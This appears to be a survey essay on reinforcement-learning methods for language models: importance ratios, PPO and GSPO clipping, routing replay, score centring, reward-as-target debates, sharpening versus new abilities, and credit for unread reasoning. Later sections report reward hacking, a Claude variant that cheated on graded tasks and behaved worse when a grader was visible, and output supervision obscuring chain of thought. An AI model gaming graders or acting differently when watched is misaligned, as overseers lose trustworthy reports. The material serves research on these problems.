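Because w is a product of one ratio per token, small deviations from 1 compound in a long response. Over 10,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.001 at every token gives a w of about 22,000, while a ratio of 0.999 gives about 0.00005. A few responses with a very large w can then dominate a batch.

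Differences that point in no consistent direction also make a batch less informative. Suppose the model writes A or B with equal probability at every position, and the sampler writes A with probability 0.51. The ratio for one token has a mean square of 1.0004, so the ratio for 10,000 tokens has a mean square of 1.0004^10,000, or about 55. Dividing the batch size by this number gives the *effective sample size*, so 1,000 responses from the sampler give about as much information as 18 from the model.

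### One ratio per token

Most methods therefore multiply each token's score by that token's ratio alone:

ĝ = R × Σₜ rₜ sₜ, with rₜ = π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / μ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, derive this formula as an approximation. Because J is the sampler's average of w × R, its gradient is the average of R × ∇w. Write each token's ratio as 1 + δₜ. Then

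w = (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

if one drops all products of two or more δs. The gradient of δₜ is rₜsₜ, which gives the token-level estimate.

The token ratio corrects the choice of a token after a given prefix. It doesn't correct how often the sampler reaches that prefix, or how the sampler continues afterwards. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write out the objective whose gradient the token-level estimate follows:

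Ĵ(θ) = Σ_s d_μ(s) Σ_a π_θ(a | s) A_μ(s, a)

Here d_μ(s) is the probability that the sampler reaches prefix s. The advantage A_μ(s, a) is how much token a raises the average reward when the sampler writes everything else.

The next table compares the estimates in the two-token example, with p = 0.5 for the model and q = 0.6 for the sampler. Only AA contributes, because the other responses earn no reward.

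| Correction | Estimate from AA | Average over the sampler's responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.36 |
| One ratio per token | 0.833 | 0.30 |
| One ratio for the response | 0.694 | 0.25 (correct) |

Going from the sampler to the model changes the expected reward by p² − q², while Ĵ gives 2q(p − q). The error is (p − q)², which is 0.01 here and would be 0.0001 if q were 0.51. When p is close to q, the error is much smaller than the difference between them.

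The approximation requires the sum of the δs to be small, so it can fail for a long response even when each δ is small. With 10,000 tokens, each at a ratio of 1.001, it gives w = 11 instead of 22,000.

Han and Hu point out as another weakness that even a careful step on Ĵ only ensures that the new model is better than the sampler. If the sampler was worse than the model being trained, the step can make the model worse.

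### PPO's clipping

PPO tries to keep the model where Ĵ is still a good guide. For each token it maximises

min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and clip moves r to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the expression | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises it |
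| +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Raises it |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers it |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | Lowers it |

Suppose the sampler wrote "ball" with probability 0.242. The token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.290 if the response was good, or falls below 0.194 if it was bad. The expression is constant beyond these points, so its derivative is zero. When the probability has moved the wrong way, as in the rows with a ratio of 0.7 for a good response and 1.3 for a bad one, the gradient remains and pushes the probability back.

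Clipping does not guarantee that the ratio stays within the interval. All tokens share the same weights, so updates from other tokens can still move the ratio for "ball" outside it.

### GSPO's single ratio

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), which the Qwen team introduced in 2025, returns to one ratio per response but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

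If each of 10,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, s is also 1.001. *HISPO* (2026) explains that GSPO clips s for the whole response and applies the same factor to every token's score. Lambert's rationale is that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does.

But making the estimate unbiased requires w, which is s raised to the power T, rather than s. The mean can also hide large changes. If one token in a thousand has a ratio of 10 and the others have a ratio of 1, s is only 1.002.

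GSPO may work because of its clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with clipping, both with and without GSPO's ratio, and the reward curves mostly overlapped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit. This objection seems weaker, because a ratio measures how much a token's probability has changed rather than whether the token helped.

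### What stabilised training in the Qwen team's experiments

In their later paper, Zheng, Lin and colleagues went back to token ratios and split each one into two factors:

rₜ = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_θ / π_old)

All the probabilities are for the same token after the same prefix. μ_old is the probability the inference engine used, and π_old is the probability the training engine computes with the same old weights. The first factor measures disagreement between the engines, and the second measures staleness. The first-order approximation requires both factors to be close to 1.

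This is harder in a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. A tiny numerical difference can change the router's choice and send the token through different weights. *Routing replay* prevents this by recording the choices and reusing them when the training engine computes the gradient. One version replays the choices the training engine made with the old weights, which reduces staleness. The other replays the inference engine's choices, which also reduces the disagreement between engines. Either version can change the model that training optimises, because the current router might have chosen other experts.

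The experiments used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 4,000 mathematics problems, and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. The sampler used 8-bit numbers and the trainer used 16-bit numbers, a deliberately large mismatch. The basic method was REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline, token ratios capped at 5, and a PPO-like clipping rule applied only to the staleness factor. Each gradient step used 1,024 responses.

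With one gradient step per batch, this basic method was the most stable and reached the best scores. Removing the ratios made training collapse quickly. Replaying the inference engine's choices brought the two engines closer but did not improve the results. Dividing by response length, as GRPO does, lowered the scores, although training stayed stable.

With more steps per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping and replay. Replaying the training engine's choices worked better at two steps, but replaying the inference engine's choices worked better at four and eight. Replaying the training engine's choices could not keep training stable when the data was very stale. Once training was stable, the runs reached similar peak scores regardless of the number of steps per batch.

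The results support using the ratios and the clipping, but they fit the theory less well than Zheng, Lin and colleagues suggest. Training stays stable when the objective is divided by length, even though this breaks the approximation. Replay improves the approximation but doesn't help when there is one step per batch. The researchers attribute this to the bias that replay introduces. That is plausible, but it means we can't predict from the theory whether replay will help.

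### A dispute over routing replay

In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that replay's bias is a reason to avoid it. An expert gets a direct gradient from a token only if the token passes through it. If the current router would choose expert 7 but the recorded choice is expert 3, expert 7 gets no direct gradient from the token, and expert 3 gets one from a token it would no longer receive. Token probabilities can't always reveal such a switch, since two experts may produce the same output.

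Their method compares how often each expert was active in the two engines over a whole response, then discards the 8% of responses with the largest differences. The remaining responses follow the current router's choices. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B together with *truncated importance sampling*, which caps each token ratio (at 2 in these tests). The table gives each method's best accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions during training.

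| Training | GRPO | With replay | With truncated ratios | With truncated ratios and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step per batch | 77.7 / 65.2 | 74.9 / 65.4 | 80.0 / 71.3 | 78.5 / 72.4 |
| 16 steps per batch | 53.4 / 40.0 | 61.0 / 48.7 | 70.6 / 62.9 | 77.0 / 67.2 |
| Asynchronous | 63.4 / 50.7 | 68.7 / 53.1 | 65.0 / 54.8 | 71.2 / 59.6 |

Filtering helped most when the data was stale. The comparison with replay is less conclusive because the replay runs had no truncated ratios, while the Qwen team used replay and truncated ratios together. A fair test would compare filtering with that combination.

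### Why adding a constant to the reward changes the gradient

Nearly all of these methods cap, clip or discard large ratios, since the exact ones are too noisy. Han and Hu analyse a side effect of this. Adding a constant to every reward changes the average gradient when the ratios are capped, though it would not with exact ratios or in ordinary REINFORCE.

To see why, take a model that writes a single token, A or B, with probability 0.5 each, while the sampler writes A with probability 0.8. The scores are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The exact ratios are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Weighted by them, the average score is

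0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0

If the ratio for B is capped at 2, the average becomes

0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.05

Adding a constant to the reward changes the estimated slope by that constant times this average. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the estimated slope is 0.25, which happens to be correct. If A earns 11 and B earns 10, the true slope is still 0.25, but the estimate is 0.25 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.75.

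Han and Hu propose estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted score instead. The covariance equals the policy gradient when the ratios are exact, and adding a constant to every reward does not change it. In the example it is 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.21 for both sets of rewards. This is still slightly wrong because the cap has removed some of the weight from B.

With one ratio per response, subtracting the group mean from the rewards already gives this covariance, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G. The average weighted score is the same vector for every response to a prompt, and it cancels because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

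With one ratio per token, it doesn't cancel, because the average weighted score depends on the prefix. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability under both the model and the sampler, whatever the weights are. The reward is 1 if the first token is A and 0 if it is B. The second token doesn't affect the reward, so the true slope is zero. After A, the second token has the probabilities from the example above, but after B, its probabilities are the same under the model and the sampler.

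The group mean is 0.5 in a large group, so responses that begin with A have an advantage of +0.5. Their second tokens have an average weighted score of 0.05. Responses that begin with B have an advantage of −0.5 and an average score of 0. The average estimate is therefore

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0 = 0.0125

Training would make A more likely as the second token only because the sampler produces it more often than the model does. Without any ratios, the false slope would be 0.075.

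The remedy is *score centring*. At every position, one subtracts the average weighted score for that prefix:

R × (f(rₜ) sₜ − Σᵥ μ(v) f(rᵥ) sᵥ)

Here f caps or clips the ratio, and the sum covers every token v that could come next. In the example, this subtracts 0.05 after a first A, which removes the false slope. The average over whole responses would be impossible to compute, but the average at one position needs only the next-token probabilities. Han and Hu recommend using the group mean alone when there is one ratio per response, and score centring when ratios are capped per token. Their argument is mathematical and includes no training experiments.

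### Drift towards the sampler

Marek and Ryabinin had introduced score centring a month earlier to explain why training collapses. Without ratios, the average update after a given prefix is

(average reward) × (average score) + covariance of reward and score

They call the first term *drift*. It pulls the model towards the sampler after prefixes that usually lead to a good result, and pushes the model away when the average advantage is negative. Neither movement depends on whether the next token affects the reward.

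Supervised fine-tuning on another model's text also pulls a model towards a different distribution, yet it is stable. Marek and Ryabinin explain that the other model stays fixed, so the pull stops once the two models' distributions match. In reinforcement learning, the sampler receives the trainer's new weights and introduces the same error again, so the next update pulls in the same direction.

Storing the sampler's probabilities for all 152,000 vocabulary entries at every position would take about 20 terabytes for a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximate the rest with the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Training this way took at most 1% longer than training without centring.

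They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with samplers of decreasing numerical precision. With 8-bit numbers, even training with the uncorrected gradient was stable for 800 steps and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the sampler stored its intermediate values in only 4 bits, training with the uncorrected gradient collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52% and truncated ratios 51%. In the harshest setting, score centring reached 30%, truncated ratios 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

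The stable 8-bit run contrasts with the Qwen team's finding that training with an 8-bit sampler collapses quickly without ratios. Marek and Ryabinin believe that mild mismatch also destabilises training, but more slowly. Their responses were short, whereas the Qwen team allowed more than 32,000 tokens. Response length may therefore explain part of the difference, but neither group tested this by varying it.

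How to cap the ratios is also an open question. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the disagreement between engines acts like a shift in the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The size of this shift depends much less on the token's probability than the ratio does. A shift of 1 raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.027, a ratio of 2.7, but raises 0.9 to only 0.961, a ratio of 1.07. A cap of 2 on the ratio therefore affects only unlikely tokens. The paper caps the shift instead, which limits the ratio more tightly for likely tokens, and reports that this gave the best average of the methods it tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

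### Engine error and stale weights need different corrections

Score centring worked less well in Marek and Ryabinin's test with stale data, where the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps. Centring combined with capped ratios did best there. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) looked for the reason by measuring the engines' disagreement and the staleness separately. They trained small Qwen models for 40 steps on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the evolution-strategies experiments. The table gives the 0.6-billion-parameter model's test accuracy in percent. The stale sampler kept its initial weights throughout.

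| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated token ratios | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| No mismatch, for comparison | 46.5 | 46.5 |

The 8-bit sampler's log-probability error stayed at about 0.02 per token. On long responses the errors added up to 8.9, a factor of more than 7,000 in the whole-response ratio. Yet the bias left after centring was no larger than the ordinary noise in the gradient. The size of w is therefore a poor guide to the harm from a mismatch, which depends on whether the errors are correlated with the gradient.

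With a stale sampler, the errors do become correlated with it, because training creates them. Each update moves the model further from the sampler and so biases the next update, which moves the model further still. Centring removes the drift, but the covariance is still measured on the sampler's distribution, which becomes less and less like the model's. Ratios correct this as long as they do not vary too much. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, truncated ratios began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half the batch.

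Li, Zhou and Lan therefore combine centring for the engine error with a clipped ratio for the staleness, and copy the new weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. On the smaller model with a stale sampler, this reached 31.7%, no better than the 32.0% in the table. The method helped on the larger model, where updating the sampler in time prevented collapses. The experiments were short and the test set had only 64 problems, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

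Li, Zhou and Lan also explain why PPO kept working with stale data in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments but scored 0.0% in their own. PPO compares the current probabilities with old ones, which Li, Zhou and Lan took from the trainer just before each batch. The clipping therefore limited only the movement within a batch, because the ratio did not include the distance already accumulated from the stale sampler. If the old probabilities are computed with the sampler's weights, the clipping limits that distance too.

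### The inference engine's policy as the objective

All the corrections so far aim to improve π, the model as the training engine computes it. But users receive text from an inference engine. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that training should improve μ instead. They split its improvement in step k into three parts:

J(μₖ₊₁) − J(μₖ) = [J(μₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ₊₁)] + [J(πₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ)] + [J(πₖ) − J(μₖ)]

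The first part is the change in reward when the new weights move to the inference engine. Training is normally meant to increase the middle part. An update with truncated ratios is meant to increase the sum of the last two parts, J(πₖ₊₁) − J(μₖ), which is the trained model's gain over the old sampler.

Differentiating J(μ) directly is not practical with a quantised sampler. Rounding is a step function, so the sampler's probabilities tend to stay fixed or jump as the weights change. Liang and colleagues instead make an ordinary update, copy the weights to the inference engine, and test the result. The test relies on the importance ratio. For responses from the new sampler,

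J(πₖ₊₁) − J(μₖ₊₁) = E[(w − 1) R] = covariance of w and R

because w averages 1. If the training engine gives higher probabilities than the inference engine to the successful responses, the inference engine performs worse. Since w is too noisy, they replace it with its geometric mean per token, as in GSPO, and replace the reward with the group advantage. When this measure shows a clear loss, they reject the update and restore the previous weights.

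They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B with an 8-bit sampler and tested them on five sets of math problems. With the new method, the larger model averaged 66.7%, compared with 64.4% for GRPO and 65.7% for GRPO with a falling learning rate. The smaller model averaged 54.0%, compared with 50.9% and 52.2%. Only the new method remained stable to the end of training.

Most of the improvement over GRPO required both steps. On the larger model, truncated ratios alone averaged 65.4%, and the acceptance test alone averaged 62.8%, below plain GRPO. Training stayed stable when the test rejected 53.5% of updates, but still collapsed when Liang and colleagues rejected 67% at random, so the test did more than slow training down. Because of the replacement for w, the test does not guarantee an improvement, and it requires extra responses to validation problems after every update. Liang and colleagues have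 not tried the method on larger models or compared it with score centring.

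## From 2022: what a reward can and cannot teach through sampled text

Even with a perfect estimate of the gradient, a model would learn about its grader only through the rewards the grader gives to the model's own texts. The estimator multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward and never differentiates the reward. Suppose one grader rewards correct proofs and another rewards proofs that look correct. If both give the same rewards to every response in a batch, they produce the same update, however much their rewards differ on other texts.

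*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from a computer game. An agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviors earned the same reward in training.

Training can also spread traits that the grader ignores. The gradient is the covariance of reward and score, so a feature of the text tends to become more common if responses that have it earn higher rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small policy, a table of probabilities trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the experiment varied how strongly a separate trait correlated with that quality. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive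 and rarer when it was negative. The changes closely followed the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. A trait that no available action displayed could not change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in language models.

### Does the reward become the model's goal?

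Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training on a reward does not generally produce a system that wants reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. In his view, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so thoughts about reward get stronger only if they were among those computations.

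His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of spotting rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. Later the robot works out that the button causes these changes. Turner asks why the robot would then want to press the button, since it made none of its past decisions in order to get the button pressed. If it cares about tidying up, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would teach the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

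Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always goes with it. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things.

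Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these guarantees hold only if the agent explores everything, including actions a sensible agent would never try. He limits his argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which do not plan with a model of the world, and says he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model.

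A language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it can write "the grader will probably want a table here" in its first training responses. If such a response earns a high reward, the update makes that sentence more likely too. Turner has since withdrawn his argument that reward-focused thoughts would arrive too late in training to become dominant, though he still expects that ordinary training alone will not turn a model into a reward optimiser.

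Other replies dispute how widely the argument applies. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, reports the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* removes part of the disagreement by separating optimisation during training from the optimisation an agent carries out when it acts. REINFORCE maximises expected reward in the sense that its average update follows the gradient of J, but this leaves open what the resulting model tries to achieve.

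Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect some reward-seeking anyway. Reward is a simple goal, and pursuing it works in every training task, whereas a habit like tidying up works in only one. The same reasoning applies to goals close to reward, such as having each action reinforced or being deployed.

Finding out what a model is pursuing requires separating the intended task from the grader's verdict. In the paper behind their post, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune it on invented documents in which the grader rewards something that conflicts with what someone else, such as the users, wants. They do this to copies of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning and compare whom each copy tries to please.

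vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This is one attempt on one model, written up during a training course, so it shows that the effect is not universal but says little about how common it is.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes another experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, where many tasks were malformed or impossible. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. Elsewhere, it behaved worse than the normal version only when the prompt announced that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. This result fits Turner's account, because training reinforced cheating only in situations with a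 grade. But a model that tries to please a grader whenever it notices one would behave the same way.

### Would a differentiable reward be easier to exploit?

The methods that replace tokens with continuous ones differentiate the reward model, so they use information about texts that the language model has not written. This information could include the reward model's mistakes.

Suppose a token has probability 0.001 and the reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 10, while all other tokens get 0. REINFORCE with eight samples misses this token in 99.2% of batches, and in those batches the update does not push the model towards the mistake. If we instead replace the sampled token with the mixture of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and extend the reward linearly to mixtures, the derivative with respect to the token's logit is 0.001 × (10 − 0.01), or about 0.01, at every step.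 The REINFORCE gradient has the same average, but it comes from rare, large updates. With few samples, a model trained by REINFORCE may never sample the token, while a model trained on mixtures moves towards it from the start.

A model trained on mixtures may also find ones that score highly but correspond to no text, because a real reward model has learned only from ordinary text.

The evidence is limited. In the GRADE experiment, the straight-through version moved far from the reference model, which may mean that it exploited the classifier or only that it learned faster. Models trained with REINFORCE-style methods also exploit rewards, as when GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols. A useful test would be to train both kinds of model on the same reward model, stop them at the same KL divergence from the reference, and have people grade the results.

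### Good answers that the model rarely writes

REINFORCE misses good answers for the same reason that it misses mistakes. If a correct answer has probability 1/1000, a group of eight responses contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes no gradient. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the update for the one group in 125 that contains a correct answer, but has no effect on the rest.

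More samples only reduce this problem, because the true gradient is also small. If a single weight φ sets the probability of a correct answer, q = σ(φ), the slope of the expected reward is q(1 − q), about 0.001 at the start. Supervised training on a correct answer follows the slope of log q, which is 1 − q, or about 1. The next table shows how long each method takes to reach q = 0.5 with exact gradients and small steps. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

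| Initial probability of a correct answer | Maximising expected reward | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

Making the answer ten times rarer makes reward training take about ten times as long, but adds only about 2.3 to the time for supervised training.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For a prompt whose responses have T tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the length of the gradient satisfies

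‖∇J‖ ≤ 6 T γ × STD^(2/3)

where STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to that prompt, and γ is the most that the logits at any position can change per unit of change in the weights. If nearly all responses earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is poor.

One can get a tighter bound from the fact that the gradient is a covariance. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two spreads, so the length of the gradient is at most STD × √E[‖S‖²], where S is the sum of the token scores. The mean squares of the token scores add up, and each is at most 2γ², because the one-hot vector minus the probabilities has a squared length of at most 2. Therefore

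‖∇J‖ ≤ γ √(2T) × STD

In the one-weight example with q = 0.001, γ is 1 and STD is 0.032. The two bounds are 0.6 and 0.045, while the true slope is 0.001. Learning must be slow when either bound is small, but a large standard deviation does not guarantee that it will be fast.

Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation tasks, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the tasks contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. One of these tasks was to answer questions about a passage, and another was to describe a table in one sentence. In both, the model often continued the input text instead. PPO changed the rewards of these prompts less than the rewards of other prompts. The correlation between a prompt's initial standard deviation and the later change in its reward was 0.48 for the questions and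 0.46 for the tables. Under supervised training, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16.

To rule out too few samples as the cause, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several randomly chosen labels per example, then rewarded a single correct label. When the correct label was not among the earlier ones, reward training failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

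A short period of supervised training before PPO helped on the GRUE tasks. On the passage questions, supervised training on 1% of the prompts, with 40% of the usual number of steps, let PPO reach 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training. This short training also left far fewer prompts with almost no variation in reward. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding a bonus for varied output did not help. A larger learning rate enlarges the updates from all prompts, so the prompts with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

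The language models in these experiments were small by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. Larger models probably write acceptable answers to simple questions more often, but the same limit applies to any task hard enough for them.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If training can only reinforce what a model already writes, it might never give the model a new ability. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, for small and large k. If training only makes existing solutions more likely (*sharpening*), pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays level.

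Pass@64 can fall even as pass@1 rises. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 99% and 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 47.5% to 49.6%, but the average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53% because the model has almost stopped solving the second problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for how such losses can occur within a task. A correct but specialised strategy can lose probability as the model shifts to strategies that are easier for it to use.

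*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. It finds that the base model could already produce the solutions that trained models write, and that the range of solvable problems often narrows as training continues. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's output did extend the range, presumably because it supplies text that the base model would hardly ever write.

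Some of the smaller studies on this side claim more than their numbers support. *What Broke & Why* reports that after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 points on pass@1, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It calls this result "decisive", but the test had 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 is a single problem. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested a one-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic at 13 checkpoints. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high initial pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but by the usual test its rise counts slightly against pure sharpening. Their stronger evidence is that simple classifiers, trained to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activations, worked about equally well at every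 checkpoint.

Other studies report clearer gains. *KARL* (2026) trained models to search for information over many steps. The trained models did better at every number of attempts and solved prompts that the base model had never solved. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, drawing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and tree shapes they had not seen, but they still struggled with some deep, lopsided trees.

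*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable subtasks can produce long solutions that were absent from the base model. For example, suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the model gets each right with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The whole solution then has a probability of about one in a million, and 256 attempts would have a 0.02% chance of finding it. If training on shorter problems raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the probability of the whole solution rises to 12%, even though the model has only become more reliable at steps it already got right half the time.

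*Composition-RL* (2026) gives some support to this idea. On chains of three linked problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after training on linked pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are averages over eight attempts, though, so they don't show whether the models could already solve the chains occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

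The two sides disagree less than it seems. A softmax gives every response a probability above zero, so no solution is outside the base model's distribution. Whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts one allows. In 256 attempts, a solution with a probability of one in a thousand turns up at least once 23% of the time, and one with a probability of one in a million hardly ever does. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) therefore considers what the model can realistically reach. It argues that reward creates abilities only when combined with something that changes what the model can realistically reach, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information. *KARL*'s search results are one example. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that test results are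 weaker evidence of a model's ability to reason if it saw the problems during pretraining.

### Credit for reasoning that no grader reads

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the grader often checks only the answer. The reasoning still receives credit. Let c be the reasoning and a the answer, so that the reward R(x, a) depends only on the prompt and the answer. The probability of the response is π(c | x) × π(a | x, c), so its score has two parts:

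∇J = E[R(x, a) ∇log π(c | x)] + E[R(x, a) ∇log π(a | x, c)]

As in the policy gradient theorem, one can replace R in the first part with

Q(c) = Σₐ π(a | x, c) R(x, a)

which is the expected reward after that reasoning. Training therefore favours reasoning that tends to lead to high-scoring answers. Q(c) does not measure whether the reasoning is sound, or whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

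Two tokens are enough to show the effect. Let the first be the reasoning and the second the answer, and let the grader give 1 for the answer A without looking at the first token. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the answer is A with probability 0.5 after a first A and 0.9 after a first B. If a weight φ makes the first token an A with probability 0.5, the slope of the expected reward with respect to φ is

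0.25 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.1

Training makes B more common in the reasoning, although the grader never reads it.

Developers could drop the first part of the gradient by leaving the reasoning tokens out of the loss. The estimated slope for φ would then be zero, and the model would no longer learn which reasoning leads to good answers. In a real model, the reasoning would still change, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, found that rewarding outputs alone can change the reasoning text.

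Developers want to be able to read a model's reasoning to check what it is doing, so they have a reason not to reward or punish the wording directly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that some graders had previously had access to the reasoning in part of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

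If the grader can't see the reasoning, R depends only on the answer. But Q(c) still varies with the reasoning, because the model conditions its answer on that reasoning.
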